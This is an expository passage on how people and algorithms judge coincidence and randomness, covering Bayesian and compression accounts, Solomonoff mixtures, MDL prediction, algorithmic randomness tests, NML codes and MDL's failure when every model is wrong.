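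An experiment in Griffiths's thesis, *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories* (2004), tests this by varying the story behind the data. The 101 students read about either self-described psychics who tried to influence 100 coin tosses or drugs meant to influence the sex of 100 baby rats. Both groups saw the same eight results, from 47 to 99 heads or males. The students required much stronger evidence to believe in psychic powers than in the drugs' effects. Griffiths used their choices between "just a coincidence" and "compelling evidence" to estimate a median prior probability of 0.0004 for psychic powers and 0.23 for the drugs.

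The average responses do not match those of a single Bayesian, though. The two groups responded alike to 63 heads and 59 males, and also to 87 heads and 63 males. Under the thesis's formula, the first match requires the prior odds on the drug to be about six times those on psychic powers, and the second requires them to be about 500 billion times as high. Griffiths fitted a separate prior to each student, and a mixture of sceptics and believers can produce averages like these. The experiment is therefore good evidence that priors matter, but weaker evidence that people combine them with the data as Bayes's rule requires.

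Another experiment in the thesis asked 93 students how big a coincidence it would be to meet groups of people with particular birthdays. The students gave a high rating to four people born on 3 August, as the model predicted, and the rank correlation between ratings and predictions across 14 sets of dates was 0.92. However, they found long lists of unrelated dates more coincidental than short ones, while the model predicted the opposite. In a follow-up survey, 23 of 73 students pointed out that the "random" birthdays were suspiciously evenly spread over the year. The model's list of patterns didn't include this one. Griffiths notes that it could be added, but this would make the model more complex, and the students had noticed the pattern without anyone listing it for them. Maguire and colleagues recommend a measure that needs no list of hypotheses with this kind of case in mind.

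### What would tell the accounts apart

Dessalles's simplicity theory also needs no such list. In *A Structural Model of Intuitive Probability*, Dessalles (2011) defines intuitive randomness by the complexity of an event's structure and tests the model on lottery sequences. Unlike the step-size code, his model allows an event's surroundings to make it simple. His website, Simplicity Theory, gives the example of coins that fall in a line. If the line is parallel to the edge of the table, its angle is easier to describe and the event is more surprising.

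These accounts are hard to separate because each can be adjusted to make the same predictions as the others. A Bayesian can add a hypothesis for any pattern that people notice, and a supporter of compression can change the code. In *Unexpectedness and Bayes' Rule*, Sileno and Dessalles even suggest that Bayes's rule is a special case of a more general rule about complexity. To distinguish the accounts, an experiment would have to fix the code or the hypotheses in advance and use a case where the accounts predict different judgments.

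A small change to the lottery experiment would distinguish Bayesian reasoning from judging by compressibility alone. Suppose the researchers told the students that the other four sequences came from people who never pick consecutive numbers. About 53% of fair draws contain at least one consecutive pair, but none of those four sequences would, so a sequence with both 22 and 23 would have to be the real ticket. A Bayesian would choose it even if it were the most compressible of the five, while someone who judged by compressibility alone would then rank it last.

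Another experiment could separate noticing a pattern from explaining it. Maguire and colleagues claim that deficiency triggers the first reaction, before people have considered any hypotheses. If so, 87 heads and 87 male rats should be equally striking at first sight, even though people then draw different conclusions from them. The first reaction could be measured by eye movements, for example. If it depended on whether people were told about coins or rats, that would count against the claim. *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning* already uses surprise and belief as separate predictors of how coincidental people find an event.

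Griffiths and colleagues have a way to fix the hypotheses in advance. They told 23 students that a non-random process had produced some sequences of eight coin tosses, and asked them to guess a hidden toss in each. Each guess became part of the sequence in a later trial, so over many trials the sequences came to reflect what the students expected from a non-random process. Eight tails made up 8.5% of the final sequences and HHTTTTHT only 0.01%, while a fair coin produces each 0.4% of the time. For these students, eight tails should therefore provide about 4 bits of evidence against chance, and HHTTTTHT about 5 bits in favour of it. Researchers could measure these expectations in one group and use them to predict another group's judgements, without adding patterns afterwards.

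## Predicting and testing without choosing a single measure

An observer who revises her model after a surprise still has to choose one measure, but she can skip that choice if she only wants to predict what will happen next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that decisions depend only on predictions, even if people find the models behind them satisfying. They also cite Epicurus, who held that we should keep every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham, who held that we should discard all but the simplest. A weighted mixture of models combines the two principles by keeping every model but giving more weight to the simpler ones.

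### A mixture of three coins

Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, and the observer gives the fair coin a weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/4. The mixture, written ξ, gives a sequence x the weighted sum of its probabilities under the three models:

ξ(x) = ¼ · p₂₅(x) + ½ · p₅₀(x) + ¼ · p₇₅(x).

To predict the next toss, she divides the mixture's probability of the record followed by heads by its probability of the record alone. This gives the same result as updating the weights by Bayes's rule and averaging the three predictions. After two heads, the terms of the sum are 1/64, 8/64 and 9/64, so the chance of heads on the third toss is (1 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.75)/18, or 61%.

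The table continues the calculation for eight tosses. The last column shows the prediction of the model with the largest weight, which is also the model with the shortest two-part description.

| Tosses so far | Weight of the 25% coin | Weight of the fair coin | Weight of the 75% coin | Mixture's chance of heads | Best single model's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
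| H | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% | 56% | 50% |
| HH | 6% | 44% | 50% | 61% | 75% |
| HHT | 11% | 57% | 32% | 55% | 50% |
| HHTH | 5% | 52% | 44% | 60% | 50% |
| HHTHH | 2% | 43% | 55% | 63% | 75% |
| HHTHHT | 4% | 59% | 37% | 58% | 50% |
| HHTHHTH | 2% | 50% | 48% | 62% | 50% |
| HHTHHTHH | 1% | 41% | 58% | 64% | 75% |

The single model's prediction jumps between 50% and 75% five times, while the mixture's changes by a few percentage points at a time. The mixture also gives a shorter code for the eight tosses, 7.7 bits compared with 8.5 bits for the best two-part description (2 bits to name the 75% coin and 6.5 for the tosses).

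A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for each model p with weight w,

ξ(x) ≥ w · p(x).

This property is called dominance. The mixture's code for x is at most log(1/w) bits longer than p's code, however long x is. Here the excess is at most 1 bit if the coin is fair and 2 bits if it is biased.

Dominance is enough to guarantee good predictions. The error at each step is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the true and predicted probabilities. Poland and Hutter (2005) give the general result, which goes back to Solomonoff, in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*. If the true source is in the mixture with weight w, the expected total error over an infinite series is at most ln(1/w), where ln is the natural logarithm. For the 75% coin, this bound is 1.39. A prediction that is off by more than ten percentage points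 adds at least 0.02 to the total, so on average there are fewer than 70 such predictions, even if the tossing never ends.

The proof has three steps:

1. By dominance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true source and the mixture, for any number of tosses, is at most ln(1/w) in natural units.
2. The divergence for the whole series is the sum of the expected divergences of the individual predictions.
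3. Each of those is at least as large as the squared error of that prediction.

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so the mixture may predict well for a long time and then make a large error.

### The universal mixture

Solomonoff's universal mixture extends this idea to all computable sources. Its probability M(x) is the chance that a universal computer fed with coin tosses produces output beginning with x. The universal a priori probability m(x) is instead the chance that the computer prints x and then halts. M suits a stream of data that may continue forever. Since some programs stop printing without halting, the probabilities that M gives to the possible next outcomes can add up to less than 1.

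To see that M dominates every computable measure p, consider a program that starts with the shortest description of p. The coin tosses produce that description with probability 2^−K(p). The program can then use the remaining tosses as a source of chance and print outcomes with the probabilities that p prescribes. It prints x first with probability p(x), so

M(x) ≥ 2^−K(p) · p(x),

up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on p or x. The weight of the true source is therefore about 2^−K(p), and the expected total squared error is at most K(p) · ln 2, plus a constant. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, this is 69 plus the constant. The observer doesn't need to know which source it is, or even to have thought of it.

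Lang shows in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* that M also exactly equals a mixture of models, in which each model's weight is the probability that a random program begins with a description of it. Switching to another universal machine can change these weights by an unlimited factor. The more usual weights, 2^−K(p), change by at most a constant factor and give the same mixture up to a constant factor. Any other weights that a program can approximate from below exceed 2^−K(p) by at most a constant factor for every model, so using them can improve the error bound only by a constant.

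### Sequences on which the universal mixture fails

Since the expected total error is finite, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. They can still fail to converge on an infinite sequence that is random with respect to the true source, meaning that the deficiency of its initial segments never exceeds some finite limit. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (Milovanov, 2020) describes an example of this failure by Marcus Hutter and Andrei Muchnik.

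An infinite series of coin tosses can be read as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. One such number, a, is the probability that a universal computer fed coin tosses halts. The digits of a are random with respect to a fair coin, but a program can approximate a from below. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over the numbers below a. If the tosses so far match the digits of a and the next digit of a is 0, any number with a 1 in that place would be larger than a, so the model predicts 0 with certainty, although the coin is fair. A universal mixture that gives this model a weight close to 1 repeats the mistake at infinitely many of the zeros in a. A fair coin has probability zero of producing exactly this sequence, so the theorem about expected errors still holds.

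Milovanov avoids the problem by going back to a single model. After each outcome, his predictor selects the computable measure q that minimises

3K(q) − log q(x),

which is the length of the two-part description plus an extra penalty of 2K(q). He proves that its predictions converge on every sequence that is random with respect to the true source p. The extra penalty leaves only finitely many models that can ever compete with p. If the sequence is not random with respect to one of them, that model's code falls further and further behind, so the predictor eventually drops it for good.

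The remaining models all end up making the same predictions as p, by a theorem of Vladimir Vovk. Suppose a sequence is random with respect to both a fair coin and a coin with a 75% chance of heads, and consider a third coin whose chance of heads is the average, 62.5%. On each toss, the third coin's probability for the outcome is higher than the geometric mean of the other two coins' probabilities. Its code would therefore be shorter than the average of their code lengths by at least 0.029 bits per toss. After enough tosses, this difference would show that the sequence is not random with respect to at least one of them, contradicting the assumption. So two models can both fit forever only if their predictions differ by a finite total amount.

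This guarantee comes with a much weaker bound on the expected total error, of order K(p) · 2^(1.5K(p)) instead of K(p). The bound is exponential because Milovanov's proof allows for about 2^(1.5K(p)) different models to be the best at some point. He knows of no sequence on which that many are, so the true bound may be much lower.

### What prediction from one model costs

Poland and Hutter studied the same question for ordinary two-part MDL. Their static predictor predicts with the model that gives the shortest two-part description of the record, as in the last column of the table. Their dynamic predictor extends the record by each possible next outcome, finds the shortest description of each extended record, and converts the differences in length into probabilities. Both converge to the true probabilities with probability one if the true source is among the models. But their bounds on the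 total error are proportional to 1/w, whereas the mixture's is ln(1/w). If the true model takes 20 bits to state, the mixture's bound is 14 and the static predictor's is 22 million.

The difference appears in the predictors' actual errors, not just in the proof. One of their examples amounts to a machine that may break down permanently on any of the first 999 days, or never. The observer gives these 1,000 hypotheses equal weight, and the machine never breaks down. Each morning, "it breaks down today" and "it keeps working" have equally short descriptions, so the dynamic predictor gives a breakdown a 50% chance every day for 999 days. Its total squared error is about 500. The mixture gives a breakdown a 1 in 1,000 chance on the first day. This chance rises slowly as the hypotheses of earlier breakdowns are ruled out, and it reaches 50% only on day 999. Its total squared error is less than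 1.3.

MDL's errors are usually less serious for coins. Poland and Hutter consider a fair coin and N equally weighted alternatives whose chances of heads are 75%, 62.5%, 56.25% and so on, each halving the distance to 50%. MDL's total error grows in proportion to N, while the bound on the mixture's error grows only with the logarithm of N. But MDL's error is spread over an enormous number of tosses and is small at each one, so they consider it tolerable in practice. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* looks for classes of coins in which MDL does nearly as well as the mixture.

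A single model can also be overconfident at the start. Suppose the observer gives equal weight to a fair coin and to one that always lands tails, and the first toss is tails. Static MDL then selects the always-tails coin and assigns heads a probability of zero on the next toss, while the mixture assigns it 1/6.

### When a single model is still wanted

The main reason to use one model anyway is that the mixture takes more computation. According to *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*, the mixture is often hard even to approximate. Poland and Hutter describe many machine-learning methods as approximations to static MDL. For example, someone who trains a neural network with a complexity penalty and then predicts with the trained network is searching for one good model and discarding the rest.

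A scientist may also want to know how the data arose, which she can't learn from a mixture of a million models. But MDL may never settle on one model, even if it predicts well. Poland and Hutter construct two sources that both assign ever higher probability to ones but take turns at being slightly ahead, so the selected model can alternate forever although the predictions converge. They prove that the selection almost surely stops changing if outcomes are independent and each possible outcome has at least some fixed minimum probability. One of the three ways of predicting with MDL in Poland and Hutter, *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, converges only if the selection stops changing.

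The choice between one model and many matters less for a single string. Milovanov (2015), in *Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning*, asks which strings an observer should expect if she repeats an unknown experiment that produced the string x. One answer is every string that belongs to at least one finite set that contains x and has an optimality deficiency of at most d bits. These are the strings with complexity up to about d if x consists of n zeros, and all n-bit strings, even for small d, if x is irregular.

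The other answer uses a mixture, in which x is drawn from a set that was itself chosen at random, with greater probability for simpler sets. The observer accepts y if, given x, the chance that the set also contains y is at least 2^−d. Milovanov proves that the two answers agree up to a change of order log n in d. When many sets contain both x and y, an extension of the earlier counting argument shows that a simpler set contains them too, so the best single set accounts for most of the mixture's probability.

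This is consistent with the large gap that Poland and Hutter found. An error of log n bits in the exponent multiplies a probability by some power of n. That makes little difference to whether y is roughly a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-trillion outcome, but it is far too large an error for predicting the next toss of a coin.

### Testing a whole family

Sometimes we want to know whether any model in a family could have produced the data. An inspector, for example, may want to know whether a record of tosses came from a coin of fixed but unknown bias. She can't determine this by testing only the fair coin, because 700 heads in 1,000 tosses would be strong evidence against a fair coin but not against one that has a 70% chance of landing heads.

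Laurent Bienvenu, Péter Gács, Mathieu Hoyrup, Cristobal Rojas and Alexander Shen developed a general theory of such tests in *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures*. A test for the family of coins works like a test of a single model, except that the score it gives each record must average at most 1 under every possible bias. Here too, one test is universal. For n tosses with k heads, the main part of its verdict, in bits, is

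log (number of sequences with k heads) − K(x|n, k).

An irregular record of 1,000 tosses with 700 heads passes the test because its shortest description is about 876 bits long, which is about the length needed to pick it out from all the sequences with that many heads. The alternating record 0101...01 has a description nearly 1,000 bits shorter than the length needed to pick it out from the sequences with 500 heads, so it fails the test and is evidence against every coin, whatever its bias.

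The general theorem uses a uniform test, which receives the measure as a second input. Its score t(x, p) must average at most 1 under p, for every measure p, including measures that no program can compute. For a suitable class C, the universal test of the class is

t_C(x) = the smallest value of t(x, p) among the measures p in C,

up to a constant factor. The data thus count against the class only as much as they count against its best-fitting member. An infinite series of tosses passes the test for coins exactly when it is random with respect to a coin of some particular bias.

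Half of the proof is short. The smallest score is at most the score for any given p, so it averages at most 1 under each p in the class and is a valid test. Any other test of the class is a uniform test that ignores its second input, so the universal uniform test dominates it up to a constant factor.

A program must also be able to approximate the score of any test from below. This is harder to show for the smallest score, since there are infinitely many biases to rule out. If the data count strongly against one bias, they also count against all the biases in a small interval around it. Finitely many such intervals cover the whole range from 0 to 1, so a program can eventually confirm that every bias is ruled out. A class is "suitable" if a program can recognise such finite coverings. The biases between 0 and the halting probability a do not form a suitable class, because no program can tell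 exactly where the range ends.

The method also covers incomplete records. Suppose miracles occur at random with a known probability, but people report only some of them, in any pattern, so a missing report is not evidence that no miracle occurred. Bienvenu and colleagues show that the universal test for such a record is the smallest score among all the complete records consistent with the reports. This test can detect too many reported miracles or a suspicious pattern of reports, but it cannot detect too few reports.

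### A measure that no data can contradict

A test that receives the measure as input can use information hidden in the measure. Given an irregular series of coin tosses, let p be a measure that makes every toss almost fair but heads very slightly more likely on exactly those tosses that landed heads. The differences can be so small that they hardly affect any probability. But anyone who knows p exactly can recover the whole series from p, so the series fails the uniform test for p, although it would pass a test without access to p.

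Leonid Levin proved that there is a neutral measure, for which the uniform test gives every infinite sequence a score of at most 1. So even with the extra information, no data could count against this measure.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two sequences, a and b, and the measures that assign probability w to a and 1 − w to b. A sequence passes if its score is at most 1. The average score under each of these measures is at most 1, so at least one of the two sequences passes. Sequence a passes when w is 1, and b passes when w is 0. The values of w for which a passes form a closed set, as do those for which b passes, and together the two sets cover everything from 0 to 1. The sets therefore overlap, and both sequences pass at any w in the overlap. A theorem from topology extends the argument to any finite number of sequences, and a compactness argument then extends it to all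 of them.

The inspector has to restrict her class of measures, because if she allowed all of them, the test could never reject anything. Point masses alone would have this effect. Requiring people to name their measure in advance would fix the problem with point masses, but someone who named the neutral measure would still be safe from refutation.

Requiring the measure to be computable removes this loophole. Given any computable measure, a program can build a sequence step by step, each time adding an outcome that the measure gives a chance of at most two thirds. After 1,000 steps, the measure's code for the sequence is at least 585 bits long, while the program that builds it has a fixed length apart from the bits that specify the number 1,000. The deficiency grows without limit as the sequence gets longer, so no computable measure is neutral.

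### Choosing the weights

A mixture replaces the choice of a model with the choice of a prior, the weights of the models, and this choice raises the same difficulty. Lopez-Wild points out in *Testing for Priors* that a statistician who wants to estimate an arbitrary distribution may need infinitely many numbers to specify her prior, and cannot plausibly have beliefs about all of them. In practice she picks a prior partly because it is easy to compute with.

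Lopez-Wild proposes starting from judgements of what would be surprising. Someone who tests irregular foreign coins may not know what to expect, but she can say that 11111111 or 101010101010 would be an odd way for the results to begin. She writes a program that lists such beginnings in levels, each contained in the one before. A measure is compatible with her list if it gives level n a total probability of at most 2^−n. This method uses the atypical data to find the measures, which reverses the usual order of a randomness test.

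A program can eventually rule out any incompatible measure by finding one level with too much probability, but it can never confirm that a measure is compatible, because a later level might still exclude it.

Some such lists have no computable compatible measure, although Lopez-Wild also states that every list has one. The measure Lopez-Wild proposes follows a branching tree of the sequences that are not on the list and divides its probability equally at each fork. Some branches may be dead ends, and no program can always recognise them in advance. There are lists that some infinite sequences avoid but no computable sequence does. If all the levels equal such a list, a compatible measure must give the list probability zero. If that measure were computable, a program could follow outcomes of positive probability and print a sequence that avoids the list, which is impossible. This problem does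 not arise for simple lists like the one about coins.

The method also requires more precision than it seems to. Suppose level n contains every series whose first n + 1 tosses are all the same. A fair coin gives this a probability of exactly 2^−n, so it is compatible. A coin with a 60% chance of heads has a 52% chance that its first two tosses match, which exceeds the 50% allowed at level 1, and every other biased coin fails too. If level n requires 10n equal tosses instead, coins with up to about a 93% chance of heads are compatible. The observer therefore expresses numerical beliefs when she chooses how many equal tosses each level requires. A coin that always alternates between heads and tails is also compatible with both versions, unless she lists that pattern separately.

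Many compatible measures usually remain, and Lopez-Wild recommends mixing them. If a program can list the measures and their weights, the mixture is compatible too. A sequence is random with respect to the mixture, and therefore typical of it, exactly when it is random with respect to at least one of the measures. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, the mixture's predictions also converge to those of each measure in it, with probability one under that measure.

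The observer still needs a way to set the weights in this mixture. Lopez-Wild leaves them to the observer's beliefs or to a rule such as equal weights, which is possible only for a finite list. Lopez-Wild also suggests that the observer could choose them with another test, this time on measures, but that would raise the same question at the next level. Dominance makes the choice less important, because halving a model's weight adds only one bit to the mixture's code length if that model is true. But the observer has to give the true model some weight, and with little data even a difference of a few bits can change the prediction.

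### What a mixture cannot do

The guarantees assume that the mixture contains the true source, or something close to it. Suppose the real coin lands heads 60% of the time and the observer uses the mixture of three coins. The fair coin fits best in the long run, so the mixture's prediction settles at 50%. Each toss then adds about 0.02 to the total squared error, or about 200 over 10,000 tosses. If the mixture also contained a 59% coin, its prediction would eventually settle at 59%, adding only about 2 over the same number of tosses. Poland and Hutter therefore suggest that anyone who doubts that the mixture contains the true source should consider methods whose guarantees do not depend on that assumption.

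An observer also can't tell from a mixture's weights that all its models are wrong, because the weights always add up to 1. If tosses alternate perfectly, the three-coin mixture ends up with almost all its weight on the fair coin. To notice the problem, the observer has to check the randomness deficiency under the mixture, which is close to 1,000 bits after 1,000 alternating tosses.

The universal mixture can never fail this check. Its code length for x exceeds K(x) by at most a constant, so no outcome has a description much shorter than its code length under the mixture. Like the neutral measure, the mixture cannot be refuted and is uncomputable. A program can approximate M(x) from below, but a prediction is the ratio of two such values. The approximations of both values keep rising by unknown amounts, so the estimated chance of heads may go up or down at any time.

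No computable predictor can keep the universal mixture's full guarantee. For any computable predictor of coin tosses, a program can generate a sequence in which each outcome had a predicted chance of at most two thirds. The program fully determines the sequence, yet the predictor's squared error is at least 0.22 on every toss, so the total grows without limit. The universal mixture would learn to predict the same sequence with a finite total error. A mixture that an actual computer can use for prediction must therefore leave out some computable sources.

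## Applying the method with computable codes

K(x) is not computable, but any program that compresses x gives an upper bound on it, and an upper bound is enough to provide evidence against a model. With real data, a statistician can therefore keep most of the procedure and replace the shortest program with codes she can run.

1. She lists the classes of model she will consider, such as "a fair coin" and "a coin of unknown bias". She fixes a code for each class, and another for naming the class.
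2. She chooses a surprise threshold α and a separate code for patterns that none of the classes covers. A file compressor will do.
3. She looks at the data, works out their total length with each class's code and chooses the class with the shortest total.
4. She takes the code length of the data under the best-fitting model in that class and subtracts the length of the data in the separate code. If the difference is α or more, the class has failed.
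5. She reports the margin between the winner and the runner-up in bits, along with the result of the test.

*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) presents the general form of MDL as choosing the class with the shortest total description. The fourth step follows a test from Ryabko and Astola's *Universal Codes as a Basis for Time Series Testing*.

### Why any code fixed in advance gives a valid test

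Let L(x) be the length of x in a prefix code that the statistician fixed before seeing the data. The earlier proof that large randomness deficiencies are rare works for any prefix code, so L(x) can replace K(x|p). If p is the true source, the saving −log p(x) − L(x) is therefore at least α bits with probability at most 2^−α. Grünwald and Roos call this the no-hypercompression inequality.

The limit also applies to the fourth step, where the best-fitting model is chosen using the data. No model in the class gives the data a shorter code length than the best-fitting one. So if the separate code gives a code length α bits shorter than that model does, it is at least α bits shorter than the true model's, which happens with a probability of at most 2^−α.

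Suppose 100 tosses give 70 heads and then 30 tails. The best-fitting coin lands heads 70% of the time, and its code uses 88.1 bits for this sequence. Suppose the separate code assigns half its probability to sequences that change face exactly once, divided equally among them. There are 198 of these, so each takes 1 + log 198 = 8.6 bits. The difference is over 79 bits, so coins of every bias fail.

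Ryabko and Astola applied this kind of test to three programs that generate pseudorandom numbers by multiplying the previous number by a constant and keeping the remainder after division. They compressed the output with ACE, an ordinary archiving program.

| Rule for the next number | Bits saved out of 400,000 | Bits saved out of 8,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 times the last, modulo 10^8 + 1 | 9,760 | 364,064 |
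| 65,539 times the last, modulo 2^31 | None | 202,016 |
| 134,775,813 times the last plus 1, modulo 2^32 | None | None |

A fair coin would produce a saving of 9,760 bits with a probability of about 2^−9,760. An archiver's output files need not form a prefix code, because the computer stores their lengths separately. For coin tosses, this weakens the limit by at most one bit, since fewer than 2^(n−s+1) files have n − s bits or fewer. Ryabko and Astola also report that tests based on two other archivers, RAR and ARJ, were more powerful than many of the tests that the US standards institute NIST recommends.

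The second generator passed at 400,000 bits and failed at 8 million. The third passed at both lengths, but a program of a few lines can print its entire output, so its true randomness deficiency is close to 8 million bits. Passing therefore shows only that this compressor found no pattern, though failing is still evidence against the model.

Weaker patterns take more data to detect. In a simulation, Ryabko and Astola generated sequences in which a 1 was followed by either digit with equal probability, while a 0 was followed by another 0 more often than not. They tested whether the digits were independent at the 1% level, which requires a saving of 6.6 bits. When a 0 followed a 0 in 80% of cases, the test detected the dependence in 512 digits. At 55%, it failed with 16,384 digits and succeeded with 65,536. At 50.5%, it still failed with 262,144, which is unsurprising because the dependence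 allows a saving of only about 0.000018 bits per digit, or 5 bits in total.

A code is universal if its length per symbol approaches the best possible for every source with stable long-run statistics. With such a code, the chance of missing a wrong model falls to zero as the data grow. *Application of Kolmogorov complexity and universal codes to identity testing* treats universal codes as estimates of Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). Some other uses of compressors have weaker support. For example, the theorems in *Using Data Compressors to Construct Rank Tests* (2007) cover only an ideal compressor that reaches K(x), and the paper recommends real ones as a heuristic.

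### The normalised maximum likelihood code

The first step requires a code for a whole class of models. Ideally, it would give every sequence the length it has under the best-fitting model in the class, but no code can do this. For two coin tosses, the best-fitting model for HH is a two-headed coin, which gives it a probability of 1, and the best for TT is a two-tailed coin, which also gives it a probability of 1. The best for HT or TH is a fair coin, which gives each a probability of 1/4. These four numbers add up to 2.5, but the probabilities of the four sequences can't add up to more than 1.

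The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code divides each of them by their sum, which gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Every sequence then costs log 2.5 = 1.3 bits more than it would under its own best-fitting coin. In general,

NML length of x = −log p_best(x) + log Σ p_best(y),

where p_best(y) is the highest probability that any model in the class gives to y, and the sum runs over all possible data y. The second term is the penalty for flexibility. It is zero for a class with a single model and grows as the class becomes able to fit more sequences well.

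Rissanen regarded the NML code as the purest form of MDL because it has the smallest possible worst-case excess in code length over the best-fitting model. Its excess is the same number of bits for every sequence. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, any other code that is shorter for one sequence must be longer for another, where its excess is larger than that of the NML code.

For 100 tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the sum is 13.2 and the penalty is 3.7 bits. Stating the number of heads first, as in the earlier two-part code, costs between 3.0 and 6.7 bits more than the best-fitting coin, depending on the result. The penalty rises slowly with the amount of data, to 7.0 bits for 10,000 tosses and 10.3 for a million. For a class with k adjustable parameters and n observations, it is roughly

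(k/2) · log(n/2π) + log V,

where V is an integral that measures how many distinguishable models the class contains. (Grünwald and Roos print V itself in place of its logarithm.) For coins V is π, and the formula gives 3.65 bits for 100 tosses. Two classes with the same number of parameters can therefore have different penalties.

The next table compares the saving with the ordinary two-sided tail probability, the chance that a fair coin gives a number of heads at least as far from 50 in either direction.

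| Heads in 100 tosses | Best-fitting coin (bits) | NML total (bits) | Saving over the fair coin (bits) | Error limit from the saving | Ordinary tail probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 97.1 | 100.8 | −0.8 | None | 5.7% |
| 70 | 88.1 | 91.9 | 8.1 | 1 in 280 | 1 in 12,700 |
| 80 | 72.2 | 75.9 | 24.1 | 1 in 18 million | 1 in 900 million |

With 70 heads, the NML code gives evidence against the fair coin, but this evidence is about 45 times weaker than the tail probability suggests. With 60 heads, the code slightly favours the fair coin. At a threshold of 10 bits, the test rejects fairness if there are at least 72 heads or at most 28. A fair coin gives such a result about once in 80,000 series, far less often than the guaranteed limit of 1 in 1,024. Grünwald and Roos accept such a conservative test because the statistician may then collect more data after a promising result and add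 up the bits saved.

The limit applies only when the model under test is a single measure, such as the fair coin. It does not apply to the margin between two flexible classes. A two-headed coin always gives 100 heads, which the NML code for coins encodes in 3.7 bits. A rival code that assigns half its probability to "all heads" uses 1 bit, so it is 2.7 bits shorter every time, whereas a valid test would allow this in at most 15% of cases. Comparing the rival with the best-fitting coin, as in the fourth step, avoids the problem, because that coin's code uses 0 bits for 100 heads. Grünwald and Roos describe another solution, in which the statistician picks the rival code first and then constructs a matching mixture for the class under test, so that the limit holds for every model in that class.

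NML also requires her to know the number of tosses in advance. With two tosses planned, HH has a probability of 0.4, but with three planned, the probability that the series begins with HH is 0.397. Someone who doesn't know when the data will end can predict each toss from those before it, giving heads a probability of

(heads so far + ½) / (tosses so far + 1),

and add up the code lengths. For 70 heads in 100 tosses the total is 91.8 bits, in whatever order they come. For 100 heads it is 4.1 bits, slightly more than the 3.7 of NML.

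For many common classes, including bell curves with an unknown mean, the NML sum is infinite. The usual remedy is to multiply p_best by a "luckiness function", which gives shorter codes to data that fit favoured parameter values. Grünwald and Roos distinguish this from a Bayesian prior, because a statistician may favour simple values hoping they will predict well from little data, even if she doubts that they are true. If she has no preference, they suggest letting the first few observations determine the function and coding only the rest.

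### Codes and samples that mislead

An error limit of 2^−α is not valid if the statistician chose the code after looking at the data, since she could write a compressor that contains them. A milder mistake, and an easier one to make, is to try 1,000 compressor settings and report the shortest length without adding the 10 bits needed to identify the setting. Ryabko and Astola give the general rule that a code combining several compressors with equal weights is longer than the best of them by at most the logarithm of their number. If she has tuned a code without adding the extra bits, most of the saving will disappear on fresh data from the same source.

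An arbitrary code length for parameters can also decide the result. Many programs store a number in 32 bits. If the statistician uses 32 bits to encode the bias of a coin, 70 heads in 100 tosses take 120 bits in total, compared with 100 bits for the fair coin, and the fair coin wins until there are 83 heads. A sign of this problem is that the winner changes when she rounds the parameter differently. Grünwald and Langford mention a real case in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, where Michael Kearns and colleagues found in experiments that two-part MDL performed badly. Murlikrishna Viswanathan and colleagues later blamed a code that ignored the precision of the parameters, and got good results after changing it.

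In small samples, the difference between reasonable codes can be as large as the margin between the hypotheses. After eight heads in ten tosses, the biased coin gives the shorter description by 0.6 bits with NML and by 1.0 bits with the two-part code. A fair coin gives a result at least this uneven 11% of the time. Stating the margin shows how close the comparison was, and a margin of a bit or two should count as undecided.

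### When no model in the class is true

Rissanen argued that MDL makes sense even if every model is wrong, because the shortest code still gives the best available description of the data. But Grünwald and Langford showed that MDL can keep choosing a bad model no matter how much data arrives.

In their example, the task is to predict a label, 0 or 1, from a list of features. Each candidate rule copies one feature. One good rule is wrong in 20% of cases, and infinitely many bad rules are each wrong in, say, 35%. All the bad rules are right in the easy cases, which make up 30% of the total. In the hard cases, the other 70%, each bad rule is right with probability 1/2, independently of the others.

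Suppose there are 100,000 labelled cases. About 70,000 are hard, and a given bad rule gets all of them right with probability 2^−70,000. The list of rules is infinite, so some rule among roughly the first 2^70,000 will have done so by luck. Specifying rule number k takes about log k bits, so specifying the lucky rule takes about 70,000 bits, and the labels then need no further bits. The good rule takes only a few bits to specify, but recording which 20% of its predictions are wrong takes about 72,200 bits. MDL therefore chooses the lucky rule, which will be wrong in 35% of new cases. Both totals grow in proportion to the data, so adding more data doesn't correct the choice.

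If the good rule is wrong in 20% of cases, the bad rules can be wrong in up to 36%. This gap of 16 percentage points is the largest the construction allows. Bayesian prediction with all the rules fails in the same way. If the code uses d · log k bits for rule k, with d greater than 1, the possible gap shrinks, but for any fixed d the failure still occurs if the good rule is accurate enough.

This happens because every model in the class treats a rule's errors as independent noise with a constant rate. But the features together can be used to tell which cases are easy, and no single rule uses this information. If the good rule's model were true, the no-hypercompression inequality would make it practically impossible for a rival to beat it by 2,200 bits. This guarantee covers only the true source, not the least wrong model in the class. A statistician can detect the failure by testing the winning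 rule on new cases, where it starts making errors despite its perfect record.

The example is artificial, and the failure cannot last forever if the list of models is finite. But Grünwald and Roos report that in 2017 Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found the same problem in ordinary linear regression, where MDL could select very poor models at fairly large sample sizes even with a finite list. Rianne de Heide also found the problem in some real data sets.

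One repair is to stop adding up bits and minimise a guaranteed limit on the error rate. For m cases and a rule c with prior weight P(c), Grünwald and Langford use

share of errors so far + √[(ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / 2m].

In the example, this comes to about 0.21 for the good rule and 0.49 for the lucky one. The method provably approaches the lowest error rate in the class for every source of data.

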